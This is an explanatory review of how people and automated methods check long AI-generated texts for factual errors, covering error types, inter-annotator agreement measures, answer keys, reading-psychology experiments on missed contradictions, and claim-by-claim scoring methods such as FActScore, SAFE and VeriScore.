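# Human detection of factual errors and inconsistencies in long AI-generated texts

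## What checking a long AI-written text involves

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft much of the prose that people once wrote, including document summaries, answers to medical questions, research reports with citations, news articles, and notes of doctors' consultations. The drafts are fluent and usually mostly correct, but some of their statements are wrong. A common safeguard is to have a person read the draft before anyone relies on it.

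To check a long AI-written text, a person picks out the statements that could be true or false, finds evidence on each, and compares the statement with the evidence. A long report may hold hundreds of such statements, and a sentence can be correct except for one phrase. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, a study of chatbot answers to medical questions, Cecil and Freedman (2026) describe how a checker can overlook an error "in a sea of generic or correct information". How often this happens is an empirical question that is surprisingly hard to answer.

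### What counts as an error

A checker can hold a text to two standards. Faithfulness means that the text contains only what its source document supports, and factuality means that it is true of the world, regardless of its source. In an example from *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), the source passage states that water has a smell, so a summary stating that "water is odorless" is factual but unfaithful. A faithful summary can also be false if it repeats a mistake in its source.

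In practice, a summary can add a true detail that its source does not contain. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) examined one-sentence summaries of BBC articles in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. One AI summary correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article did not give the year. The journalist's own summary also added the year. Maynez and colleagues thought such additions acceptable when true, but noted that researchers had not reached a consensus. A checker should flag the year if asked to test faithfulness to the article, but not if asked to test factuality.

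The word "hallucination" can mean either failing, depending on who uses it. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) give it another meaning, output that conflicts with the model's input or its training data. By their definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics, although the answer is false because the Paris games have since taken place. Readers cannot inspect training data, so this definition is more useful to developers than to people checking a text.

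Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, offer a simpler scheme for checking a text against a source: the evidence supports a statement, contradicts it, or leaves it undetermined. Suppose the source is the minutes of a town council that voted seven to two to close a library in September, provided that the bus company extends a route. If an AI summary puts the closure in June, it contradicts the minutes, and the checker can point to both passages. (An AI text can also contradict itself, for example if the vote is seven to two on page one and unanimous on page nine.) A sentence about residents protesting outside the hall is an unsupported addition. The protest may have happened, but the minutes contain no evidence either way, and the checker has to read all of them to be sure of that. If the summary cites "Harlow and Pitt, 2019" for a remark about reading scores and no such paper exists, the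 reference is fabricated, which a checker can discover only by searching outside both texts.

The remaining type is omission. Every sentence in the summary is true, but it gives the vote and the date and leaves out the condition about the bus route. *OmitEHR* (Lin and Welch, 2026) calls omissions the most common failure in AI summaries of patient records. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three audits of AI-written clinical notes in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors.

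Studies differ in which types of error they count, and so in what they treat as a "miss". In their guidelines, Cecil and Freedman told the first annotators that verifying references was not part of their job, and they provided no label for missing information. Faulty references and missing information still appeared in the comments on sections that later reviewers judged to be wrong.

### Scoring the checkers

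Recall and precision measure how well a checker does. Recall is the share of the real errors that the checker finds, and precision is the share of the checker's flags that are real errors. Both require a list of the real errors, which researchers call an answer key. Measures of agreement between checkers do not require an answer key, which is much of their appeal.

A hypothetical report contains 200 claims, 10 of them wrong. Splitting a text into claims has its own difficulties, but here the 200 are given. Two checkers, A and B, each flag five of the errors and no correct claims, but only one error is flagged by both.

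| | B flags | B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| A passes | 4 | 191 | 195 |
| Total | 5 | 195 | 200 |

Each checker has a recall of 5/10, or 50%, and a precision of 5/5, or 100%. They give the same verdict on 1 + 191 = 192 of the 200 claims, so their percentage agreement is 96%. Someone who saw only the percentage agreement would think the checking was excellent.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. As Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, set it out, kappa is the observed agreement minus the chance agreement, divided by one minus the chance agreement. Each checker flags 5 claims in 200, or 2.5%, and passes 97.5%. If they placed their flags at random, they would both flag a claim 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.0006 of the time and both pass it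 0.975 × 0.975 = 0.9506 of the time. Chance agreement is therefore about 0.9513, and

kappa = (0.96 − 0.95125) / (1 − 0.95125) = 0.00875 / 0.04875 ≈ 0.18.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure that also works with more than two annotators and with missing labels, so it suits long texts whose parts were read by different people. It equals one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. For two checkers and a yes-or-no label, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, reduces it to 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n₀ × n₁), where n is the number of labels, d is the number of items on which the checkers differ, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of "pass" and "flag" labels. The example has 400 labels, 390 passes and 10 flags, and the checkers differ on 8 claims. Alpha is therefore 1 − (399 × 8) / (390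 × 10), again about 0.18.

Raw agreement is high because errors are rare. Of the 192 shared verdicts, 191 concern claims that neither checker flagged. Two people who never flagged anything would agree 100% of the time and have a recall of zero. The problem grows with length. If the text had another 200 correct claims and both checkers passed them all, agreement would rise to 98% while kappa would barely change, at 0.19. Kowalska and colleagues show the same effect with two vets who graded dogs' eyes. The vets agreed on 88% of the left eyes, but kappa was only 0.18 because almost all the eyes fell into one category. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the two categories were about equally common, agreement was still 88% but kappa was 0.77. They recommend reporting agreement separately for each label. For the "flag" label in the original 200 claims, that is twice the number of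 shared flags divided by the total number of flags from both checkers, 2/10, or 0.20.

Long AI answers produce this pattern. Pairs of Cecil and Freedman's annotators agreed on 85% of their judgements of sections, but their alpha was about 0.15.

However, a low kappa does not show that the checkers are bad. A and B raised no false alarms and together found nine of the ten errors, but two careless people flagging correct claims at random could have produced the same table. Distinguishing these cases requires an answer key.

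### Where an answer key comes from

In the example, the number of wrong claims was given. In a real report nobody knows that number, and the checkers' marks can't supply it. A study is meant to find out what the checkers missed, so it needs a more accurate list of the errors than they produce.

A poor answer key makes the scores misleading. If a researcher treated A's flags as the truth, B would have a recall of 20% and a precision of 20%, and four real errors that B found would count as false alarms. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) compares two people who marked errors in the same texts. On the longer texts, one annotator scored against the other's marks had a precision of 18% and a recall of 22% under strict matching, and 31% and 38% under looser matching. Keeping only the errors that everyone agrees on is no better. Cecil and Freedman's first annotators were unanimous about an error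 in only six of 1,741 sections. An LLM judge (a language model instructed to find errors) had a precision of 2% against a key built from unanimous verdicts, and 90% after experts had reviewed the disputed sections.

Researchers also cannot assume that a text written by a professional is accurate. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

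One solution is to plant errors by altering statements in a text, record each change, and count how many the checkers find. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) points out that natural errors are infrequent, unpredictable and costly to label. The method is older than AI writing. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a study in which a journal sent reviewers published trials with nine major errors added, and the reviewers identified 2.6 on average. Planting errors gives a clear measure of recall but a less clear one of precision, because the text may also contain errors of its own, and a checker who finds one gets no credit unless somebody investigates.

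Planted errors may not resemble real ones. In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026), an automated check on answers drawn from databases stopped 70–90% of the planted errors that required a language model's judgement, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the system had produced on its own. The gap could be smaller for human checkers, or reversed if researchers plant subtler errors than a model would make. Omissions are especially hard to plant. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed inspection. The others failed mostly because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

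Planting errors in a text can also make them unnaturally common. People searching images miss a much larger share of targets when targets are rare than when they are common, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that this affects trained radiologists and airport screeners too. Well under 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage checks contain a target, according to Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. If reading works like visual search, which is an assumption, people will catch a larger share of the errors in a text with many planted errors than they would at work.

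Pooling starts from the errors that a model actually made. Researchers gather suspected errors from several sources and then ask a reviewer to judge each one, a step known as adjudication. The idea comes from tests of search engines, where nobody has time to judge every document. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021) explains that assessors judge only some of the documents that the competing systems retrieved, and most scoring methods treat the rest as irrelevant. Cecil and Freedman collected suspected errors from an LLM judge and from first-pass annotators, who read each answer before anyone had pointed out an error. Medical experts and fact-checkers then separately reviewed 834 sections.

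Such a key omits any error that nobody suspected, so it overstates recall, especially for whoever contributed to the pool. The contributing LLM judge had a recall of 71% against the medical experts' key and 80% against the fact-checkers'. New runs of the same model with the same instructions, which did not contribute to the pool, had a median recall of 67% and 74%, and a different model had 59% and 65%. The size of this bias varies. *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection* (2026) tested search systems and found that the bias reversed 19 pairwise rankings across three collections of documents and none in a fourth. Adjudicators can also be wrong. Cecil and Freedman's medical experts changed their verdict from "no error" to "error" in 8% of cases after reading the comments that came with a section. Some of those comments were doubtless right, but a persuasive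 wrong comment would also change verdicts.

Statisticians can try to estimate how many errors are missing from the pool by using the overlap between two checkers' finds. Software engineers have long done this for defects in code and designs. To estimate the total number of errors, the formula in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) adds one to each checker's number of finds, multiplies the results, divides by the number of shared finds plus one, and subtracts one. For A and B, this gives (6 × 6)/2 − 1 = 17 errors, when the true number is 10. If they had shared two finds, the estimate would have been 11. The method assumes that the checkers find errors independently, and its estimates are very unstable with so few finds.

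The last option is to wait until someone exposes the errors after publication. These errors got past the publisher's actual checks, which no experiment can fully reproduce. But exposure is slow and selective. *Does haste make waste?*, a study of corrections to papers on COVID-19 treatments, found a median delay of 76 days and a maximum of 511, and prominent journals were somewhat over-represented. Recall can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many errors the same editors caught before publication or how many are still in print.

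The research on human checkers uses all of these keys. Laboratory experiments with planted contradictions can show whether readers notice a conflict and what makes them more likely to notice it. Annotation studies show what people overlook in text a model actually produced, but their findings are only as reliable as the adjudicated key. Experiments with reviewers of AI drafts can isolate the effect of a warning or a checking aid, because the researcher decides who receives it. Published cases, such as invented references that passed peer review, prove that these failures happen in ordinary work and sometimes show how, but they cannot show how often.

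## Laboratory studies of readers who miss contradictions

Psychologists have been planting errors in texts since at least the 1970s. Most of these texts are short, ranging from a single sentence to a story of about sixteen sentences. Readers either already know the truth or have just read the statement that the error contradicts, so they don't have to look anything up. They still miss a large share of the errors, and the experiments give some idea why.

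### A wrong word that nearly fits

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two", although they know that the Ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson documented this "Moses illusion" in 1981. In their first experiment, participants saw each question on a screen for five seconds and missed the error in 52.3% of the distorted ones, according to *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a doctoral thesis that tabulates two decades of such studies. The experiment had only four distorted questions, so the exact figure is less reliable. Erickson and Mattson also checked that participants knew the facts, so ignorance does not explain the result. When they had participants verify statements instead of answering questions, the rate fell to 26.5%. A third experiment, which used questions again, gave 35.8%. Other researchers reproduced the illusion in French and Dutch,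 usually at a rate near 30%.

The usual explanation is partial matching. The words "animals", "of each kind" and "Ark" bring the story of the Flood to mind, and the reader compares "Moses" with the person the story calls for, Noah. Both are Old Testament figures who received commands from God that involved water, so the match is close enough for the reader to accept the name and turn to the number, which the question seems to be about. Less similar names cause fewer errors, as this explanation predicts, and the illusion disappears when Nixon replaces Moses. In a Dutch experiment by van Oostendorp and de Mul, people accepted 29% of statements with a closely related substitute and 16% of those with a more distant one.

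Studying the facts beforehand helps people only slightly in spotting distortions. Reder and Kusbit (1991) had some participants study the relevant facts just before the test. These participants answered faster and more accurately overall, but they still fell for 31% of the distorted questions, compared with 35% for facts they had not studied. According to a Carnegie Mellon University summary of Reder's research, the rest of the question activates the familiar story so strongly that people don't notice the mismatch.

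Barton and Sanford (1993) had participants read about an air crash and then say where the survivors should be buried. According to Büttner's table, 60% noticed the problem. Only 17.5% noticed when the question was about burying the injured, although the injured are also alive. "Survivor" explicitly means someone who lived, while "injured" only presupposes it, and most readers did not work the meaning out that far. Even "the surviving dead", a self-contradictory phrase, alerted only 23%, presumably because "dead" fits so well with "bury". Expectations about the scene also mattered. Across various wordings, between 26% and 46% of participants noticed the problem when the crash involved a plane, and between 73% and 93% when it involved a bicycle.

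Psychologists call this shallow or "good-enough" processing, in which readers work out a sentence only as far as the task seems to need. In *Susceptibility to Semantic Illusions*, Hsu and Kaiser describe the common diagnosis as top-down reading, in which readers get the meaning more from their expectations than from the words. Readers are therefore most likely to miss an error where the sentence draws least attention to it. Brédart and Modolo gave people French statements with an "It was..." phrase. People missed the wrong word 9.2% of the time when it was in that phrase and 34.1% of the time when it was elsewhere in the statement. Baker and Wagner (1987) asked readers to underline false information in short paragraphs. Readers found 80% of the false information placed in main clauses and 69% of that placed in subordinate clauses.

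### Two statements that cannot both be true

Unlike the error in the Moses question, a contradiction within a text can be noticed without outside knowledge, but the reader must connect two statements. Markman (1979), in *Realizing that you don't understand*, gave schoolchildren essays containing inconsistencies. Even 12-year-olds judged a sizeable proportion of these essays comprehensible, and children of all ages did worse when the contradiction was implicit. Yet the children could recall the statements when asked, could draw the necessary inferences, and were not generally reluctant to question the experimenter.

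According to Markman, readers can notice an inconsistency only if they store both statements, draw any inference that connects them, hold the results in mind together and compare them. In follow-up studies, Markman had children repeat the two sentences to make sure that both were in mind, and warned children that the essay had a problem. Markman concluded that third to sixth graders can carry out all of these steps but do not do so spontaneously.

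Adults who are looking for contradictions also miss them. In *The illusion of knowing*, Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982) told 94 psychology students to look for contradictions in texts that might contain them. An experimenter first read out a practice text and explained its two contradictions. Each student then read three texts, two of which had a contradiction between the last two sentences. Half the students read single paragraphs, and the other half read the same paragraphs after two introductory ones. To get credit for finding a contradiction, a student had to write down the numbers of both sentences and explain the conflict.

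The researchers also varied the grammar of the contradiction. In a text on politics, the second-to-last sentence mentions erratic changes in voters' opinions. One version of the last sentence goes on to explain "this stability in the opinions of the electorate", as if the text had already established it. The other version introduces the stability as a new conclusion, "thus stabilizing political opinions". The students found these shares of the contradictions:

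| | Presented as already established | Presented as new |
|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | 42 of 47 (89%) | 32 of 47 (68%) |
| Three paragraphs | 30 of 47 (64%) | 18 of 47 (38%) |

Glenberg and colleagues explain the grammatical effect by whether the wording makes readers look back. Readers who meet "this stability" search the earlier text for the stability it refers to and fail to find it. New information prompts no search, so they simply add it to what they have read. (One sentence in the results states the effect backwards, but the counts make its direction clear.) The two statements were still next to each other when introductory paragraphs were added. The researchers think these paragraphs gave readers more ideas to which the last sentence could attach, and so more ways to make sense of it without comparing it with the sentence before. They add that the effect of the introductions might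 reverse if readers were preparing for an essay examination and used them to build an overall picture of the subject.

The "illusion of knowing" in the title means missing a contradiction while rating one's understanding of the text 3 or 4 on a four-point scale. In the hardest condition, 24 of the 29 students who missed the contradiction gave such a rating. Across all the conditions, readers gave a high rating 68% of the time when they missed the contradiction and 80% of the time when they found it, so a high rating was a poor sign that a reader had found it. Glenberg and colleagues suggest that people assume they understand what they are reading until something interrupts them, such as an unfamiliar technical term or a reference they can't resolve.

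The data suggest that these confident misses were spread across the students rather than produced mostly by a careless few, so an employer probably couldn't prevent them simply by picking better checkers. Among the students who read three paragraphs, 18 had no confident misses, 23 had one and 6 had two, almost exactly what chance would produce if everyone were equally prone to them. This is a weak test, because each student saw only two contradictions. The students also weren't holding back for fear of raising false alarms, since 17% of those who read one paragraph and 30% of those who read three reported a contradiction in texts where none had been planted.

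Otero and Kintsch (1992), in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, tested readers' recall of short paragraphs that contained contradictory statements. Many readers had not noticed the contradiction. These readers often remembered only one of the two statements, or neither, or they explained the conflict away.

Otero and Kintsch simulated the results with a two-phase model of reading. In the construction phase, each sentence activates a loose collection of ideas, some of them irrelevant. In the integration phase, as Richter and Singer (2017) describe it, activation builds up in the ideas that have the most connections with one another, and the rest effectively drop out. This normally makes a text coherent, but it can also hide a contradiction. The council summary, for example, gives the vote as seven to two on one page and unanimous on another. If a reader already pictures a united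 council, many of their ideas connect to "unanimous" and few to "seven to two", so "seven to two" loses activation and drops out before the reader has compared them. Otero and Kintsch argue that people who miss contradictions read normally, except that they hold too strongly to their overall interpretation or their prior beliefs.

A simulation that reproduces the results does not prove that readers' minds work this way. The recall test also came after the reading, so readers could have forgotten a statement after they finished reading. Still, the account would explain how a reader can lose one of two clear statements, which partial matching does not.

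When the statements are further apart, readers have usually stopped thinking about the earlier one by the time they reach the later one, so something has to bring it back to mind. Frick and Schüler (2026), in *Validation of illustrated texts*, tested this kind of gap with short stories. In one, two old men watch a card game in the park, and after about 70 words of unrelated background, one of them wants to go back to the chess game. They describe a model in which the word "chess" automatically reactivates related material from earlier in the text. The reader then links the old material to the new and checks the link by simple pattern matching. These processes continue in the background while the reader goes on to the next sentence, which happens as soon as the text seems coherent enough. Readers can miss a contradiction if the earlier statement does not come back, if it comes back too late,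 or if it comes back but a card game seems close enough to a chess game.

### Slower reading without awareness

Researchers often study these background checks by timing people as they read. *Children's comprehension monitoring of multiple situational dimensions of a narrative* describes a typical text, in which Mary is a strict vegetarian and, a few sentences later, orders a cheeseburger and fries. Readers spend longer on the cheeseburger sentence when it conflicts with something earlier, and the delay often carries over to the next sentence. Many psychologists took this as evidence that people check texts effectively as they read.

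Singer, Spear and Rodrigo-Tamarit (2023), in *Text validation*, tested whether readers are aware of it. Their first experiment reproduced the delay. In the second, people judged whether the critical sentences were consistent with the story, and they missed almost half of the inconsistencies. In the third, the critical sentences became direct questions, and people did as well on the inconsistent items as on the consistent ones. So they remembered the earlier information and could use it when asked directly.

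Frick and Schüler repeated the judgement task in three online experiments with 180, 276 and 233 people, who judged every sentence against everything before it. Participants missed 42–44% of the contradictions within the text in the first experiment, 38–39% in the second and 32–35% in the third. Adding a picture of the earlier scene, such as the men at their card game, made no reliable difference, although the researchers expected it to help.

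Some of these misses may not be failures to notice. Nearly all the sentences were consistent, so participants may have got into the habit of answering "consistent", and seven people in the first experiment gave that answer every time. Few participants seem to have supposed that the men in the park had played both games. When those in the first experiment later had to say which game the story mentioned, only 9–12% chose "both" for the contradictory stories, while 66–74% chose the version that came first. In the later experiments, participants also made the opposite error. When a story had mentioned only "a game", which does not conflict with chess, people who saw no picture still marked the chess sentence as inconsistent in about a quarter of cases.

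Singer and colleagues propose that readers check for contradictions passively and that the results may not reach awareness. But they measured reading delays and judgements in separate experiments, so the average delay could come entirely from the half of cases in which a reader would have noticed the problem. A better test is to measure responses to only the errors that a reader misses. The Glasgow thesis *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies* did this with eye movements and brain responses. It found some signs of unconscious processing, but the effects were weak and, according to the thesis, need replication. Readers also don't always slow down at inconsistencies. In *Online inference making and comprehension monitoring in children during reading*, children's eye movements showed no sensitivity to inconsistent words in one experiment. In the next, the children read inconsistent words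 for longer and looked back more.

### What instructions change

Readers still miss many errors after a general warning, as the students looking for contradictions did. More specific changes to the task help more. In an experiment by van Jaarsveld and colleagues (1997), people judged whether questions were accurately phrased. They missed the distortion in 32.9% of the distorted questions when the instructions gave equal weight to speed and accuracy, and in 18.3% when the instructions stressed accuracy. None of the studies in Büttner's table tested paying people for correct answers, so the instruction to favor accuracy is the closest they come to an incentive.

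People seem to detect errors less accurately when they have another task to do at the same time. Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) found that people who only had to watch for distorted questions were right 62% of the time, while people who also had to answer the questions were right 40% of the time. Someone who reads an AI report in order to use it also has a second task besides watching for errors.

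A warning may raise detection by helping people tell good sentences from bad ones, or just by making them quicker to object to anything. The second effect raises recall but lowers precision. When Kamas and colleagues printed the critical word in capitals, people caught more distorted questions, but much of the gain came from a greater readiness to object. Büttner suspects that this readiness also contributed to the difference between watching and answering. A hint about content worked better. After a preliminary question that brought out how the wrong name differed from the right one, people were correct on 59% of the distorted questions, compared with 47% after an irrelevant question.

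Showing people an example of the kind of error they are looking for also appears to help. In some of Frick and Schüler's stories, the only conflict was between a picture and a later sentence, and participants in the second experiment caught 42% of these conflicts. For the third experiment, the researchers added a worked example of such a conflict to the instructions, and detection rose to 56%. False alarms on comparable stories without pictures rose only from 25% to 27%, so people had probably become better at spotting the conflict. However, the two experiments used separate samples, and the researchers did not set out to test the effect of the example.

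In the extreme case, a version of the survivors question directed attention to the problem itself, and everyone in Barton and Sanford's experiment noticed it. Similarly, people readily accept that an AI summary contains an error once somebody has pointed it out.

### Errors written by a model

Psychologists wrote the errors in the studies described so far. Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, used errors that a language model made when describing photographs. Twenty-seven people, aged 19 to 30, looked at each photograph for six seconds and then read a one-sentence description, word by word, while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Half of the 120 descriptions contained a hallucination, meaning a word that did not match the photograph. Participants judged 84% of the descriptions correctly.

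When people caught a hallucination, the wrong word produced a stronger response than a correct word. The difference appeared about a tenth of a second after the word and again in later periods that researchers associate with attention, meaning and reanalysis. When people missed a hallucination, their responses to wrong and correct words did not differ significantly at any point. Zhu and colleagues then trained classifiers to use the recordings to distinguish hallucinations from correct words. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, classifiers trained and tested on the same person scored 0.91–0.94 for caught hallucinations but only 0.49–0.53 for missed ones.

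Zhu and colleagues conclude that the missed errors never set off the brain's usual process of checking. That may be true, but they had few missed errors to analyze. Participants caught nearly nine in ten of the hallucinations, which left about seven misses per person, and the study had a good chance of detecting only medium or large differences. The brain response that tracks how well a word's meaning fits its context did not differ significantly between caught and missed hallucinations, and the researchers suggest that people may have registered the conflict without knowing it. If the brain processed missed hallucinations like correct words, the classifiers should also have easily told them apart from caught ones, but their scores for that comparison were only 0.49–0.55.

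The stronger EEG response may be what makes people notice the error, or it may only reflect that they have noticed it. If it only reflects noticing, then a weaker response in people who missed the error adds little to the fact that they missed it. The safest conclusion is that the study found no clear sign of unconscious detection when people missed an error, though there may have been a response too weak to show up in these recordings.

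A reader who does not notice the error itself has to rely on other signs. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland and Austria, about their use of ChatGPT between December 2024 and January 2025. Of the 187 who used such systems, 68% said they had come across hallucinations. Among those, 58% said they recognised hallucinations mainly by poor content quality, and another 5% relied on intuition or common sense.

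People can only describe the hallucinations they caught. If poor quality gives errors away, the errors reported in a survey like this will mostly be of poor quality, whatever the uncaught ones are like. One respondent acknowledged this problem, saying "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Some respondents also gave a judgment more than the cue that led to it. For example, one user remembered answers that were "inconsistent or simply wrong" but did not say what revealed the errors.

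A language model produces probable wording, and a false statement can be as probable and as well phrased as a true one, so readers can't rely on poor writing to warn them of errors. Ryser and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted fluent, well-structured answers more, whether or not they were correct, and trusted answers with references even when the references were fabricated or irrelevant. These results would be expected if readers assume that a text is correct until something interrupts them. A wrong year in a smooth sentence gives them no reason to stop and look again, as an awkward sentence would, because the wrong year fits the grammar and the subject as well as the right one.

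## Checking a text claim by claim

Readers often miss an error because nothing in the sentence makes them stop to check it. A checker who splits the text into short claims and judges each one has to consider every claim, including those that don't look wrong. Researchers developed this procedure mainly to grade language models, but a person can use it to check a single document.

Take an invented biography: "Edda Thorsby was a Norwegian botanist, born in Bergen in 1902. She described four species of moss and directed the city's botanical garden from 1941. Her lectures were unforgettable." The usual steps are:

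1. Split the text into atomic claims, each carrying one piece of information. The first sentence makes four claims (Norwegian, botanist, born in Bergen, born in 1902), the second makes three (the moss, the garden, the year 1941) and the last makes one.
2. Drop claims that nobody can check, such as the one about the lectures.
3. Rewrite the others so that each makes sense alone, which researchers call decontextualisation. "She directed the city's botanical garden" becomes "Edda Thorsby directed the botanical garden in Bergen".
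4. Look for evidence on each claim in a source document, an encyclopedia or the web.
5. Label each claim as supported or unsupported. Some versions have further labels for contradicted or irrelevant claims.
6. Add up the labels, usually as factual precision, the share of claims that the evidence supports.

A person or a language model can do any of these steps. In the study that made the method popular, people did most of the work with a model's help. In 2026, models usually do all of it, and researchers check samples of the output.

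### FActScore

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) asked three AI systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted a list of the claims in each biography, and freelancers corrected it. Other freelancers compared each claim with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. The biographies contained 26 to 41 claims on average, depending on the system, and checking each biography cost about $4. Pairs of freelancers who labelled the same biographies agreed on 88–96% of the claims.

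The researchers split sentences into claims because a single verdict on a whole sentence can't show which of its claims are supported. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

A text's FActScore is the fraction of its claims that the source supports. A system's score is the average over its texts, excluding refusals. The method assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that the source does not contradict itself, and that all claims matter equally.

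By this definition, a text with a single correct claim would score 100%, as *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) points out. The software released by Min (2023) therefore applies a length penalty to texts with fewer than 10 claims, multiplying the score by exp(1 − 10/n), where n is the number of claims.

Suppose an encyclopedia article supports six of the eight claims about Thorsby, but gives her birth year as 1904 and does not mention her lectures. FActScore counts uncheckable claims as unsupported, so the text's precision is 6/8, or 75%. The penalty is exp(1 − 10/8) = exp(−0.25) ≈ 0.78, which lowers the score to about 0.58.

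Min and colleagues also automated the checking. One model splits the text into claims, a search program finds five relevant Wikipedia passages for each claim, and another model uses them to judge whether the claim is true or false. For each of the three systems, the best version came within two percentage points of the score from human labels. But this compares only totals, so a true claim marked false can cancel out a false claim marked true. ChatGPT's verdicts on individual claims were better than a smaller model's, yet its totals were further from the human ones for two of the three systems, because most of its mistakes went in the same direction. A method can therefore estimate how many claims are wrong without reliably identifying which ones.

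The totals also depend heavily on the models that do the checking. *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) replaced the original models with openly available ones. GPT-4's biographies scored 73% and 60% with the two original versions and 50% with the new one, although the scores of the ten systems tested correlated at over 0.99. The method is therefore good enough for ranking systems, but not for counting the wrong claims in a report.

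### SAFE and F1@K

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims using Google because no single Wikipedia page contains everything that is true of a person. Zhao, Liu and colleagues describe its steps in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025). A model splits the text into claims, rewrites each one to stand alone, and drops those that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, it writes a search query and reads the results, five times by default, then decides whether they support the claim. Running SAFE without parallel processing took them nearly 29 minutes and $0.49 per response, compared with 40 seconds and $0.02 for FActScore.

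Wei and colleagues compared SAFE with human labels and re-checked some of those labels. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access label 786 claims from biographies. SAFE's labels matched the majority's on 84% of the claims, and FActScore's on 70%. FActScore often rejected true claims because the evidence was on another page. For example, the actor Lanny Flaherty's page does not name the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but the film's page does. Zhao and colleagues' own method reached 89% by trying Wikipedia first and making one Google search if that failed. They think SAFE's repeated searches mostly returned duplicates and distracting material.

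SAFE also came with a new score, F1@K, which takes into account how much a text contains. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, use the same score. If C is the number of claims, S is the number of supported claims and K is the number of supported claims that counts as a complete answer, then

P = S / C

R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P × R / (P + R),

or zero if S is zero. Researchers call R "recall", but it measures how much supported content a text has, not how many errors a checker finds.

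Evaluators have to choose K themselves. Song and colleagues set it to the median number of claims they extracted per response, which was 26 for biographies and 11 for a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT. *FactAlign* (2024) uses 100.

If the checker drops the claim about Thorsby's lectures, C is 7 and S is 6, so P is 6/7, or 0.86. With K = 26, R is 6/26, or 0.23, and F1@26 is 2 × 0.86 × 0.23 / (0.86 + 0.23) ≈ 0.36. The same text would score 0.92 with K = 6 and 0.11 with K = 100.

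Correcting the birth year would raise F1@26 from 0.36 to 0.42, but leaving the wrong year in and adding six more supported claims would raise it to 0.62. A higher F1@K therefore doesn't mean that a text has fewer errors for a reader to catch. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the score favors longer texts and consider it debatable whether it should.

### Deciding which claims to check

FActScore and SAFE extract claims from everything in a text, which suits biographies better than answers full of advice, opinions and examples. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted claims such as "3.2 is a number" and produced four overlapping claims about one museum, beginning with "Longwood House is a place". Their method, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims, each describing one event or state with the details needed to identify it. The model receives each sentence with up to three sentences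 before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns. When three people compared claim lists from SAFE and VeriScore, they preferred VeriScore's in 93% of 360 judgements.

VeriScore then searches Google for each claim and uses up to ten results. To test this, Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using the search results. They marked 55% as supported, 3% as contradicted and 42% as inconclusive. The automated version merges the last two groups into "unsupported", so most of its unsupported claims are ones that the search results could not settle, and anyone who treats them all as false will raise a lot of false alarms. For one such claim, that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era, Song and colleagues searched extensively and found no evidence either way.

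*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) introduces Claimify, which only produces the list of claims. A model removes the uncheckable parts of each sentence and then looks for ambiguity. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. If the context shows which meaning is intended, the model rewrites the sentence. Otherwise it discards the whole sentence, even if parts of it are clear. Finally, it splits the remaining text into claims and puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

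Metropolitansky and Larson compared several methods for extracting claims from text, using 396 answers from Microsoft's Copilot. For each sentence, they counted how many of the checkable details the method included in its list of claims and how many of the uncheckable ones it left out.

| | Checkable details included | Uncheckable details kept out |
|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 87.4% | 26.2% |
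| VeriScore | 56.1% | 96.9% |

The first column limits the rest, because a checker who works from the list will miss errors in any detail it omits. VeriScore left out 44% of the checkable details, and even Claimify left out 12%. These figures come from Claimify's own designers, who used a language model to decide which details were checkable. In a sample of 80 sentences, 95% passed their manual review.

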